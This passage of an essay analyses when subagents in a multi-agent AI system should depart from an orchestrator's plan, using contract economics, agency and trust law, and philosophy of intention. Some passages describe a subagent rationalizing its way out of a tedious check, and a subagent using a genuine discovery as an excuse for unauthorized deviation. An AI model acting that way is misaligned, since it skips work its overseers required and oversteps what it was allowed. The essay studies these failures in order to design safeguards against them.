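Suppose, for illustration, that an employer will need either task A or task B, with equal probability. The right task is worth 10 to the employer and the wrong one 4, while the burden on the worker is 2 for A and 3 for B. A sales contract that fixes A in advance has an average joint value of 7 − 2 = 5. If the employer can instead wait to see which task is needed, the average is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. But if the burden of B is 12, an employer who pays a fixed wage will still order B whenever it is needed, and the average joint value falls to 3. The worker should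 then keep B outside the area of acceptance. Authority is therefore most useful when the employer is unsure what will be needed and the worker does not much mind which task it is.

In Simon's model, the employer gives orders after learning what is needed. Firms that trade with each other have no shared boss, and in 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership plays a similar role between them. The owner of a machine may decide how to use it in any situation the contract does not cover. This residual control right affects what the parties do beforehand, because it determines how well each can bargain when a gap appears.

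Suppose a workshop makes parts for a manufacturer on a machine the manufacturer owns. The workshop could spend 6 on training its staff, which would raise the value of their later trade by 10. The contract cannot cover the training, so the two bargain over the extra 10 after the money is spent. If they split it equally, the workshop gets 5 and loses 1 on the training, so it does not train anyone. Economists call this hold-up. If the workshop owned the machine, it could use its new skills to earn an extra 8 from another customer. In bargaining with the manufacturer, it would then get those 8 plus half of the remaining 2, for a total of 9, which is more than the training cost.

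However, giving the workshop ownership of the machine weakens the manufacturer's motive to invest. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarize the result, ownership should go to the party whose advance decisions, of the kind a contract cannot regulate, matter more for joint profit. Dekel and colleagues see the same preference for allocating decisions in contracts generally, which typically assign broad categories of rights, and in constitutions, which drafters leave vague so that later generations can adapt them.

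### Contracts written in payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, questioned whether the inability to describe the future explains any of this. The usual models let the parties calculate how much they can expect to gain from an investment, even when they cannot say what they will be trading. The parties must therefore have probabilities for their future payoffs. Maskin and Tirole prove that under fairly general conditions such parties can do as well as parties who can describe everything, a result known as the irrelevance theorem. The argument has four steps:

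1. In advance, the parties list the combinations of payoffs that may arise and use numbers in place of actions. For example, action 1 might be worth 10 to the buyer and cost the seller 4, while action 2 is worth 6 and costs 5. For each combination, the contract gives the number of the action to carry out and the payment.
2. After events have unfolded, both parties learn which actions are possible and what each is worth. They can now match the numbers to real actions.
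3. A court cannot check the payoffs or the matching. The contract therefore requires one party to announce them and allows the other to challenge the announcement, with large fines for whoever turns out to be wrong.
4. The fines make honesty the best policy, so the parties end up with the payoffs that a complete contract would have given them.

The challenges work by offering choices. Suppose one party claims an action is worth 7 to him when it is really worth 10. The other can offer him either the action or 8 in cash. If his claim were true, he would take the cash, so he exposes the lie when he takes the action. It is easier to expose a party who leaves out a possible action, because Maskin and Tirole assume that a court can verify whether a given action is feasible. The parties seldom need to use the full procedure. One can propose a single action, and the other can accept it or pay a small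 fee to start the announcements and challenges.

They also give a simpler contract for a special case. A buyer will need one particular good, but nobody can yet say which. The right good will be worth 10 to her and cost 4 to make (figures added here), and any other good will be worthless. The contract lets the seller describe a good later, and the buyer then either accepts it for 10 or refuses it and pays nothing. The seller has an incentive to offer the right good because he keeps the whole gain of 6. If the parties want to share that gain, he can pay her 3 when they sign.

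The theorem requires that the contract give the same payoffs in situations that differ only in details that don't affect anyone's payoffs. Maskin and Tirole illustrate the limit with a worker whose widgets turn out blue if he works and red if he shirks. Nobody cares about the colour, but a contract that mentions it can reward effort without exposing him to bad luck in the widgets' quality. If the parties cannot foresee the colours, they have to tie his pay to quality, which exposes him to that risk. A detail that nobody values can therefore still matter as evidence of effort. An orchestrator might similarly judge a subagent's care by a log entry that has no value in itself, but it can request the entry only if it has thought of it.

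Maskin and Tirole do not propose that anyone use these procedures. They conclude that if indescribable events make real contracts incomplete, economists need a theory of less than fully rational parties. Tirole (1999) describes the same tension between assuming that parties are rational and assuming that they find it costly to contract. The objection concerns the theory's foundations more than its findings, and Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls the literature's findings about ownership valuable.

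### Renegotiation and complexity

The simple contract for an unknown good works only if a refusal is final. Suppose the seller offers the right good and the buyer refuses it. Both can see that trade would still create a gain of 6. If they renegotiate the price and split the gain equally, she pays 7 instead of 10, so she always refuses. If the seller were sure of getting 10, he would spend 2 in advance to cut his production cost from 4 to 1. But he expects to renegotiate, which means the saving of 3 would raise his share by only 1.5, so he does not invest.

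Hart and Moore (1988) found that the parties' freedom to rescind a contract and negotiate a new one severely limits how they can build later revisions into it. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, adds complexity by assuming that only one of n possible trades will turn out to be efficient. A fixed price would let the seller keep his saving if the contract named the right good. Segal also assumes that nobody can prevent renegotiation. As n grows, the outcome under any long-term contract, even one that depends on later announcements, approaches the outcome with no advance contract for the trade. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, respond to Maskin and Tirole with a model intended to give incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation.

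Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is common, but they doubt that rational parties would have to allow it. The parties could register their contract publicly and agree that whoever reveals a second, secret contract collects a large fine from the other, so each would have a motive to reveal any new deal. Maskin and Tirole also show that the theorem can hold even with renegotiation if the parties are at least slightly averse to risk. The contract can set a random fine that is worth nothing on balance to the recipient but that the payer strongly wants to avoid. This deters false challenges without giving the other party a reason to provoke them.

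Evans (2008), in *Simple efficient contracts in complex environments*, reaches a more favourable result than Segal in a setting that includes Segal's. The contract gives one party authority to set the terms of trade and the other a non-expiring option to trade on those terms. If the parties can bargain indefinitely, this contract generally has an efficient equilibrium. It also has other equilibria, and the result depends on using the threat of a worse one to reward investment.

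These replies justify incomplete contracts only where the parties want different things and cannot bind themselves. Two copies with the same payoffs have no reason to lie about what an action is worth or to refuse a good one to get a better price. They could replace the announcements and fines with a single instruction to do whatever turns out to be worth most. So the theorem would be close to trivial for copies if its premise about payoffs held.

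### When nobody foresaw the payoffs

The orchestrator in the file example did not foresee the payoffs. A planner with the foresight that Maskin and Tirole assume would have known that deletion is sometimes worth −20, and how often, even without knowing that a live service would be the cause. It could then have decided whether to use a holding folder or spend effort on checks. Karni and Vierø's planners, who assign a probability and a value to "none of the above", have some of this foresight, but an orchestrator that has never considered that possibility has none.

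Telling the subagent to do whatever turns out to be worth most works only if it can value what it finds. The subagent may see that a service reads a file without knowing that an outage would cause a loss of 20. To estimate that loss, it has to know who depends on the service and how much a failure would matter to the user. The orchestrator may have left this information out of the context because it seemed unrelated to converting files. Letting the subagent choose again also doesn't undo what the orchestrator decided on its old forecast before anyone could discover the service, such as which tools to give the subagents.

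### The cost of thinking ahead

Many missing contingencies would have been easy to find. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, distinguishes a foreseeable event from one that somebody has foreseen. Everyone knows that the price of oil can rise, but parties to a contract may still not think of linking their price to it. In Tirole's model, people know that a standard design may be flawed but not what the flaw is, and they can put effort into looking for it.

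A buyer and a seller start with design A. With probability ρ, another design that neither has thought of would be worth Δ more to the buyer. If they discover this only after delivery, the change costs a, which is less than Δ. They then bargain over the remaining gain, Δ − a.

Suppose that the probability of a problem, ρ, is 1/5, that fixing it is worth Δ = 10 to the buyer and costs a = 2, and that the two share gains equally. A buyer who discovers the problem too late pays 6 to have the design changed, of which 2 covers the work and 4 is the seller's share of the gain. The 4 only passes from buyer to seller, so finding the problem in advance saves the pair an average of 1/5 × 2 = 0.4, while it can save the buyer up to 1/5 × 6 = 1.2. He may well spend 0.8 on lawyers to look for it, which leaves the pair worse off overall. The seller offers a discount on the standard design because she expects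 to profit from later changes, and this weakens the buyer's motive to search but doesn't necessarily remove it.

Contracts can therefore be too complete as well as too incomplete. Tirole also predicts that each side will look mainly for problems that would hurt itself, and that parties will write less complete contracts when they deal with each other repeatedly or belong to the same firm.

An orchestrator and its copies resemble a single firm because no copy charges another for changing the design, so only the cost of the change itself matters. With the figures above, the orchestrator should spend up to 0.4 on looking for the flaw and, if it misses it, fix it later. When a change is impossible, as with a file that nobody can restore, a becomes the whole loss, so much more thought in advance is worthwhile.

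### When the executor knows of more options

Someone who delegates a decision may know about fewer options than the person who will make it. Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni study a principal who delegates to an agent. The agent is aware of more actions than the principal and knows more about how well each will perform. They show that the agent may prefer to leave the principal unaware of some actions. In an application to finance, an intermediary tells an investor about very safe and very risky investments but not about those in between.

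A small example, not taken from their model, shows how the intermediary can benefit from this. In a good market, a moderate investment is worth 8 to the investor and a risky one is worth 6, but the intermediary prefers the risky one. In a bad market, both would choose a safe investment worth 0. Good and bad markets are equally likely, and only the intermediary will know which it is. An investor who knows all three options forbids the risky one and gets 4 on average. An investor who doesn't know about the moderate option allows the risky one, because that is better than always playing safe, and gets 3 on average.

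A subagent that shares the orchestrator's objective has no motive to hide options, but it can still leave them out of a short report. If the subagent reports only that a service is using a file, the orchestrator will compare deleting the original with keeping it, and order the subagent to keep it. It may not realize that the subagent could point the service to the converted file and then delete the original.

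Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. In their model, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it, an agent has less reason to gather information if a well-informed principal is likely to overrule it, so a principal can sometimes benefit from staying uninformed because the agent can then believe she won't interfere. That argument depends on an agent that wants its own way, but the distinction itself fits copies well. An orchestrator that keeps the final decision but sees only a summary has formal authority over the choice, though the subagent has largely made that choice by writing the summary.

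### What carries over to copies of one model

Wages and hold-up mostly don't matter among copies that share an objective. A subagent does not need a share of the profit to do its part, and it cannot threaten to withhold its work until the orchestrator pays more. Grossman and Hart's reasons for assigning ownership are therefore of little help in choosing which copy should decide. Proof is still a problem, though in a different form, because the orchestrator has to check a subagent's claims for mistakes even if it need not fear lies.

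Copies also lack much of what makes incomplete contracts work among people. According to *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, parties often write simple contracts and renegotiate later, relying on reputation, repeated dealings and norms of reciprocity where the law cannot support the renegotiation. A subagent that stops existing when its part is done has no reputation to protect, so if it handles a gap in its instructions well, the reason has to be its objective or its training.

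The shared objective can also fail. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that when an artificial agent's stated reward differs from what its principal values, each may do well at the other's expense. Economists have found that strongly rewarding work that is easy to measure draws effort away from work that isn't, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect creative problem-solving. One remedy in economic theory is to "sell the firm" to the agent, so that it bears all the consequences of its decisions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's counterpart for an artificial agent is to give it information about the wider returns its task contributes to. An orchestrator therefore has a further reason to state the purpose of the whole job and to judge the subagent's work by it.

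Even perfectly loyal copies differ in context and awareness, which affects who should decide. Suppose that a subagent would handle a surprise wrongly one time in twenty, that the orchestrator would always get it right, and that asking lowers the value of the job by 0.1. If a mistake lowers the value by 20.8, as deleting a file in use does, asking avoids an average loss of 1.04 and is worthwhile. If a mistake lowers it by only 0.2, asking avoids an average loss of 0.01, and the subagent should decide for itself. An orchestrator can therefore specify who decides based on how large a loss a wrong decision could cause, without listing the possible surprises. Asking is worthwhile only if the subagent's report includes enough of what it saw, since otherwise the orchestrator may decide worse than the subagent would have.

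### How the law fills gaps

The Restatement (Second) of Agency, a summary of American law published by the American Law Institute in 1958, has a rule for agents who meet an unforeseen situation that their authorization does not cover. If contacting the principal is impracticable, and the two have not agreed otherwise, the agent may do what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in his charge.

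In the file example, this rule would let a subagent keep the original if it could not reach the orchestrator. It would not let the subagent connect the service to the converted file, because that would gain about 0.2 over keeping the original and prevent no further loss. A subagent that can send a message should ask. The rule also applies only when the authorization doesn't cover the situation. The instruction to delete every original, like the contract for peas, covers the awkward case if read literally, so someone has to interpret it according to its purpose before the rule can apply.

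Under American trust law, a settlor puts property into a trust, sets its terms, and may die long before the trust ends. Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, lets a court change the terms because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, if the change will further the trust's purposes. The change must follow the settlor's "probable intention" as far as practicable. The circumstances may already have existed when the settlor created the trust, as the live service did when the orchestrator wrote its instruction.

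The trust rule is broader than the agency rule because it covers changes that improve matters as well as emergency measures. But it gives the power to a court, so a trustee who thinks the terms have become unsuitable cannot rewrite them alone. An orchestrator can divide authority in the same way by letting any subagent pause a harmful step but reserving changes to the plan for itself or a person.

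Applying the probable intention standard means working out what one particular planner would probably have wanted, which is much the same as rebuilding the plan. Courts that fill gaps in contracts often ask instead what reasonable parties would have agreed to. A contract has at least two sides, so the unstated wishes of one are not enough to fill the gap.

The two standards can give different answers. Suppose the service belongs to another team and the orchestrator's user cares only about disk space. The orchestrator would probably have ordered deletion anyway, but two teams that share a server would reasonably have agreed that each must ask before deleting files the other is using. Or suppose the user wants to keep every original in a nearly worthless folder for sentimental reasons. Reasonable parties might not have thought of this, but the orchestrator would have wanted the subagents to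 respect it. Probable intention is the better guide to what the user wants, while the reasonable agreement protects people who had no part in writing the instruction.

A court has to infer a dead settlor's wishes from documents, but a subagent that is a copy of the planner can also draw on the dispositions they share. It can check its answer by asking what reasonable parties would have agreed. That check relies on more than the shared dispositions, at least if the subagent can consult written rules or the people affected.

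### Norms from outside the instruction

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that artificial agents need outside help to fill the gaps in their instructions. In their example, a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes and learns to do so in an empty room. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot will knock it over. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that her community disapproves of breaking it, and that she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and both sides could rely on those terms when they agreed to it.

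These norms vary too much for anyone to list. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and then nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that designers can build the norms themselves into a system, just as they can't write a complete contract. They propose instead building systems that predict what a community would condemn in a given context and give it negative weight, much as people internalize guilt. They distinguish this from learning one person's preferences, because norms are stable patterns in a group's behaviour.

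In 2018 this was a research plan. Language models have since learned much about human norms from text, and developers add written norms of their own. A current model could easily explain why the box carrier should avoid the vase. But the car wash question showed that a model can have learned about a constraint and still leave it out of a decision, and the same could happen with an implied term.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) continues this work using agency law. Kolt identifies familiar problems in artificial agents, including unequal information and the scope of their discretion. But he doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on systems that make opaque decisions at great speed and scale, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

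Outside norms are most useful when they are clear. Few people would defend deleting another team's active files without asking. Custom is less clear if the service is an abandoned experiment that has run unattended for two years, and reasonable administrators might disagree about whether to look for its owner first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people in doubt can turn to lawyers and courts, but leave open whether artificial agents will need institutions of their own for this. Within a single job, the nearest equivalent is an orchestrator or a person with the authority and enough information to decide.

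## Telling a real surprise from an excuse to deviate

An orchestrator that lets its subagents replan after a surprise has to define what counts as a surprise. "Replan if you meet something I did not foresee" is too broad, because every file in an archive has details, such as its exact name, size and date, that the orchestrator never considered. A subagent could truthfully report that nobody had planned for a 3.7-gigabyte video from March 2011 and leave it unconverted. It could justify deviating at any step this way, so the plan would constrain nothing. The argument that a rebuilt plan can be faithful to the original is of little use until someone can say which discoveries justify rebuilding it.

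### When to reopen a settled question

A person following their own plan faces the same problem. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) says people plan because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Plans help with neither if people keep reconsidering them, so Bratman's default is not to reconsider an intention.

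Some new beliefs override the default. Someone who learns that the planned action is impossible has to reconsider, while someone who finds a further reason in its favour does not. Bratman calls beliefs between these extremes prima facie triggers. A woman on her way to the theatre might learn that the tickets cost more than she expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Bratman asks whether she would change her mind if she reconsidered, and if so, whether the improvement would be worth the effort. Suppose the concert is worth 3 more to her than the play, but the effort of working out new arrangements for dinner and the journey home is equivalent to a loss of 5. She would switch if she reconsidered, but she is right not to reconsider because the effort would outweigh the gain.

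She can't make this calculation every time, because it is itself a form of deliberation. People mostly rely on habits, which Bratman judges by their long-run results. If a habit of reconsidering only in certain circumstances serves someone well enough overall, it is reasonable to follow it in a particular case. The results include effects on other people. A friend who knows that you rarely cancel lunch will be more willing to arrange one with you.

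This invites an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rules in ethics. If a habit is justified only by its good results, why follow it when breaking it would clearly produce better ones? Bratman accepts that when it is obvious to an agent that changing course is worthwhile, she has to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment. Subagents often have such a reason. A copy with a small part of the orchestrator's context should distrust its judgment about what the whole job needs, but not its observation that a process has a file open.

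Bratman's exception allows replanning even without a surprise. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you sick. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you gain nothing by drinking. Edward McClennen recommends a policy of carrying out such intentions, because people who have it get the money. Bratman replies that a reasonable person would not drink, because by the afternoon it is obviously a bad idea. But nothing that happens in the afternoon is unforeseen, so an executor that may replan only after a surprise would have to drink.

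Bratman conjectures that McClennen's stricter approach may suit artificial planners. Their designers can build in whichever policy of reconsideration works best in the long run, without having to follow it themselves when it looks wrong. This reasoning fits a program with a fixed architecture better than a language model, which can read the policy, work out why it exists and raise Smart's objection.

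### Reconsidering and being tempted

*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) describes a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. Someone who resolves at noon to work in the evening already expects to be tempted that evening, so the temptation is no reason to change the plan when it comes. Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat.

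Some revisions are reasonable. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after one day is far thirstier than they had imagined, persisting would be stubborn. It is also not weak-willed to give up a resolution after becoming convinced that it rested on a false premise, but Holton adds that the conviction must not be a rationalization that the desire produced.

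An agent may find it hard to tell whether this condition holds in its own case. Temptation often changes what people believe as well as what they want, and Holton's *Rational Resolve* (2004) accepts that these changes need not be irrational. A smoker who has resolved to quit may sincerely conclude that one more cigarette will do no harm. Holton therefore argues that it can be rational not to reconsider either what to do or what would be best.

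This depends on a distinction between reconsidering a resolution and rehearsing it. Reconsidering means suspending the resolution while deciding whether to keep it. Holton compares this to removing the bolts from a sluice just to feel the force of the water. Rehearsing means reminding oneself of the resolution, and perhaps of the reasons for it, while it stays in force. In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, children could ring a bell and get one cookie, or wait for an adult and get two. Those who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting. Those who succeeded looked away, sang, or occasionally told themselves that they were waiting for two cookies. Holton thinks seeing the cookies made children reconsider, while the reminders did not.

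In the lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) separates two principles that an orchestrator could apply to its instructions. Under the weaker one, you should not form an intention if you believe that you should later reconsider and revise it. The stronger one also rules out an intention that you would be right to revise if you reconsidered it, even if you should not reconsider. An order to check every converted file by hand might pass only the weaker test. After 300 files without an error, a subagent that reconsidered the order might reasonably conclude that the next check wasn't worth making. The order can still be sound if the orchestrator expected 300 clean files and they give no reason to reconsider it.

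A subagent can be in a similar position without having cravings. If training has rewarded finished tasks, a model partway through a tedious check may generate plausible reasons why the check is unnecessary. Rereading the instruction and its purpose is a rehearsal, but writing out a case for skipping the check already suspends the instruction. That text also stays in the subagent's context and can influence later steps.

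### Criteria for a real surprise

Bratman's account explains why a subagent should not reconsider its plan at every new detail, and Holton's explains why its own conviction that the plan has failed is not enough to justify departing from it. Three questions can help decide whether a discovery justifies a departure.

A discovery is a real surprise if the plan would have assigned a different action here had the orchestrator known that this could happen and that a subagent could notice it. This excludes names and dates, which would have made no difference to the orchestrator. The test depends on what the orchestrator would have done knowing the possibility, not the outcome, because otherwise every stroke of bad luck would count as a surprise. For example, an orchestrator that accepted one outage per thousand deletions would still have spared the file that caused the outage if it had known which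 one it was. A remaining weakness is that the subagent has to answer on the orchestrator's behalf, and one that has already talked itself into deviating will easily imagine that the orchestrator would agree.

*Did the planner consider this difficulty and accept it?* If so, the difficulty is part of the plan, like the temptations of the evening in Holton's example. The orchestrator may have considered a difficulty even if its instructions don't mention it. It can prevent some mistakes by stating which difficulties it has accepted, such as "Some videos take up to an hour to convert. Convert them anyway." But accepting a mild difficulty doesn't mean accepting a severe one, as when someone who agreed to a day of mild thirst ends up in agony.

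*Does the claim of novelty rest on something others can check?* Others can compare a claim with a process list or an error log, but they have no way to check "the user would probably prefer this." The question tests only the evidence for a surprise, and a real surprise may leave none that others can inspect. It is still useful because the answers to the other two questions depend heavily on the subagent's own judgment. The check is more reliable if the copy that performs it has not read the subagent's argument, since a copy that starts from the same reasoning is likely to reach the same conclusion. The copy also has to check the fact itself, because a note in a folder that says "these files are in use" proves only that someone wrote it.

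A subagent may discover something that would have changed the plan and whose downsides the planner had not accepted. If nobody else can check the discovery, the subagent should report it and avoid any step it cannot reverse.

### A service, a slow video and a failing disk

If a subagent finds that a live service is reading an original file, that is a real surprise, and the subagent should keep the file. The orchestrator would have ordered this if it had thought of such services, and nothing in its instruction suggests that it was willing to break them. Anyone with access to the machine can also check the process list to confirm that the service is running.

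Another subagent, following the instruction about videos, notices forty minutes into a conversion that the video uses a compression format the instruction never mentioned. It proposes to leave the file unconverted. The format is new, and anyone can check that. But suppose a converted file is worth 1, minus 0.1 for each hour the conversion takes, and an unconverted file is worth 0. A one-hour conversion is then still worth 0.9. The subagent should finish the conversion, because the orchestrator would have given the same order for this format and explicitly accepted the delay.

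In a third case, the progress log shows an estimate of nine hours for a video, far more than the one hour the orchestrator accepted, and the system log shows that the delay is due to a failing disk. The converted file would still be worth 0.1 after losing 0.1 per hour, so the delay alone would not have changed the order. The failing disk would have, because the orchestrator would have wanted everything copied off it first. The subagent should report the disk at once and, if it can't reach the orchestrator, start copying. It should not use the failing disk as a reason to skip slow videos stored elsewhere.

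The failing disk shows how a real discovery can serve as an excuse. The subagent's claim about the disk is true, relevant and easy to check, but it supports only some departures from the plan. Whoever applies the criteria must therefore ask whether the discovery supports the particular change the subagent proposes.

### When discretion pays

Subagents will sometimes misapply any criteria, so the orchestrator also has to decide whether to allow them discretion at all. Suppose that a subagent can either follow the plan for every file or depart from it whenever it believes it has met a surprise. The difference depends on five quantities:

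- u, the share of files that involve a surprise
- h, the share of those surprises that the subagent recognizes
- G, the average gain from handling a recognized surprise instead of following the plan
- f, the false-alarm rate, or the share of ordinary files that the subagent mistakes for surprises
- L, the average loss from a false alarm

If the subagent misses a surprise, it follows the plan, as it would have done without discretion, so nothing changes. Discretion therefore gains G on a share u·h of all files and loses L on a share (1 − u)·f. It pays when

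u·h·G > (1 − u)·f·L.

In the file example, an access record that puts the chance of a live service at 5 per cent makes keeping the file worth 0.85 more than deleting it. Keeping a file that is safe to delete loses 0.2. Suppose that 2 per cent of files have such a record, that the subagent recognizes 80 per cent of them, and that it raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary files. The two sides are then

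0.02 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.0136 and 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0098,

so discretion pays. If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, the right side rises to 0.0196 and discretion loses. The two sides are equal at a rate of about 6.9 per cent.

With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about three alarms in four are false, because ordinary files are much more common than surprises. Discretion is still worthwhile because handling a surprise gains more than four times what a false alarm loses. With these values of G and L, it is worthwhile if at least 19 per cent of alarms are real. An orchestrator that judged its subagents only by how often they were right to deviate could withdraw discretion when it was still useful.

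Requiring the subagent to give evidence that others can check lowers both the recognition rate h and the false-alarm rate f. If h falls from 80 to 50 per cent and f from 10 to 2 per cent, the two sides become 0.0085 and about 0.0039. Discretion is then worthwhile again, although the subagent misses half of the surprises.

Other drawbacks can reverse the result. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, discretion gains only 0.0038 per file, so it isn't worth having if the effort of thinking about each file outweighs that gain. L also rises when other subagents have arranged their work around the plan, as Bratman's point about coordination suggests. But if a surprise means a live service is visibly reading the file, G is 20.8 and the left side is about 0.33. Discretion is then worthwhile even if the subagent raises an alarm on every ordinary file, because keeping the whole archive is better than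 deleting it when services read 2 per cent of the files.

An orchestrator can estimate u only for surprises in general, because estimating the rate of a particular surprise, such as a live service reading old files, would require foreseeing it. The records of earlier jobs can supply the general rate, as in Grant and Quiggin's inductive approach. A developer can estimate f more easily, by running subagents on ordinary files and counting the departures. To estimate h, the developer can plant surprises, but only ones the developer has thought of, and subagents may recognize those more easily than others. G is uncertain because a few severe losses can dominate the average, and a short record may contain none of them.

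### Bold and cautious agents

In 1990, computer scientists began testing policies for when to reconsider a plan. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot that earns points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid, where new holes appear as it works. The robot followed a design by Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack, in which a filter removes options that conflict with the current plan. In Pollack and Ringuette's version, a new hole got past the filter if it was worth more than the current one by at least a set margin. With a margin of 4, for example, a robot on its way to a 5-point hole would ignore a new 8-point hole but stop to consider one worth 12.

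In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their plans on a fixed schedule. Cautious agents reconsidered at every tick, intermediate agents after a fixed number of ticks, and bold agents only after completing their current plan. If reconsidering took as long as a move, a cautious agent would need twenty ticks to cover ten squares. A bold agent would need only ten, but would walk past any better hole that opened on the way. Bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed very fast. The results also depended on how much the agents knew and how reliably their actions worked. Later experiments that repeated and extended these tests also found that the value of filtering depends on the environment.

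These results support the general form of the inequality, since reconsidering is worthwhile when relevant changes are frequent enough to justify the effort. They are less informative about unforeseen contingencies. A Tileworld agent can't predict when the next hole will appear, but its model already includes new holes and their value, so it never encounters a kind of event that its designers left out.

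Later researchers looked for better signals for when to reconsider than elapsed time. Under one formal definition, an agent is optimal if it deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. Bratman's standard is more demanding, because the change must also be worth the effort of deliberating. Van Zee and Icard treat reconsideration as metareasoning, or reasoning about whether further reasoning is worthwhile, and test several strategies in a Tileworld. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes a rule by Schut and colleagues under which the agent deliberates if the distance to its intended hole is greater than its average distance from all squares divided by the number of new holes. If the intended hole is 5 steps away and the average distance is 8, the agent deliberates when four holes have appeared (8/4 = 2) but carries on when only one has (8/1 =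 8). Cariani objects that the rule ignores relevant factors, including what the holes are worth.

Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider its present intention when an alternative is much better in at least one respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Either many more points or a much shorter distance would be enough. He argues that this trigger should work better than a fixed schedule, but he has not yet tested it in simulations. The trigger would keep a subagent from reopening its plan over a file's name or date. But it responds only to features the subagent already monitors, so a live service using the file would set it off only if the subagent was already tracking something like which processes have the file open.

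## What current multi-agent systems do when the plan stops fitting

When a subagent's instruction no longer fits, some current multi-agent systems require it to finish its part before it can reach the orchestrator, while others let it pause and ask at any step. Recent experiments compare these designs, though somebody had planned for most of the "unexpected" events in them.

### Instructions fixed at the start

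The programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all let a main agent delegate to isolated subagents, often several at once. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent on 166 office and research tasks, and judged that delegation should help in 89 of them. Most of the open-source models did better and finished in fewer steps with subagents, but cost more. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse with subagents. In another test, with one DeepSeek model, a planning agent laid out the delegation before any work began, and the main agent then delegated too much. The results show that dividing the work can hurt performance even when nothing unusual happens, though the tasks do not isolate the effect of surprises.

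Some research systems fix more of the plan in advance. Before execution starts, AutoAgents and Skill-MAS design a team of agents for each task and set the order in which the agents work. Each agent can choose its own steps, but nobody revises its assignment if the task changes.

### Waiting until a subagent returns

AOrchestra, the system described at the start, replans each time a subagent returns. Ruan and colleagues tested it mainly on tasks that change little while the agent works. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed 53 per cent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 34 per cent for the best rival. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents repair faults reported in real software projects, it solved 82 per cent against 64. With DeepSeek-V3.2, however, it solved 76 per cent of the software problems, fewer than the 84 per cent solved by Mini-SWE, a simple single agent.

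Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, point out a delay in designs of this kind. Suppose that a subagent runs for H steps and that its instruction stops fitting at a random moment, with every moment equally likely. If the orchestrator can respond only at the end of the run, the delay D is equally likely to be anything from 0 to H. If a correction helps only within δ steps of the mismatch, the probability that it comes in time is

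P(D ≤ δ) = δ/H.

If a subagent needs at least 40 steps to do coherent work and can recover only if help arrives within 5 steps of a problem, the probability of getting help in time is therefore at most 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. The average delay in a 40-step run is 20 steps. For example, if a subagent's storage fills up at step 12, the orchestrator cannot assign it more until step 40, 28 steps later. A better orchestrator would not help, because it would still have to wait until then to act.

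The calculation assumes that the subagent continues to the end. A subagent that recognizes the problem can return early with an error message, and the orchestrator can then respond at once. But AOrchestra's next subagent starts with a new context, so it has only what the orchestrator passes on from the first subagent's work. The bound is most relevant when a subagent does not notice the mismatch or tries to work around it.

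### Asking in the middle of the work

Feng and colleagues' own system, POrchestra, lets a subagent pause at any step and ask for a change to its goal, context, tools or step budget. Its message includes the state of the work, the requested change, and evidence from its tools. The orchestrator can end the assignment or revise it. After a revision, the same subagent continues with everything it has already seen and done. In the file example, a subagent could report how many files it had converted, ask what to do about a file that a live service reads, and attach the line of the process list that names the service.

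The delay then depends on how soon the subagent recognizes a problem and decides to ask, and Feng and colleagues' proof sets no limit on that. In one of their recorded runs, a subagent had to find Greenland's 2020 population as Wikipedia gave it at the start of 2021. Its search tool and page reader couldn't retrieve old versions of a page. It made 26 tool calls before asking for help, and the default budget was 30 steps. The orchestrator added a tool for running code and an example of how to query the page's history, and the next call found the figure. A subagent that hasn't considered live services would delete the file without asking.

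Feng and colleagues compared POrchestra with seven other systems on 165 GAIA tasks, 100 problems from SWE-Bench Verified and 128 scenarios from Gaia2, a benchmark in which events occur while the agent works. They used Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator in the systems that had one, and repeated the tests with three different models as the subagents. On average, POrchestra's success rate was 9.1 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest rival. The relative gain was about 20 per cent on Gaia2, 6 per cent on GAIA and just over 1 per cent on SWE-Bench, where it amounts to one extra problem out of 100 with each model.

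The group of Gaia2 scenarios called Adaptability bears most directly on changes of plan. The table gives the percentage that each system solved.

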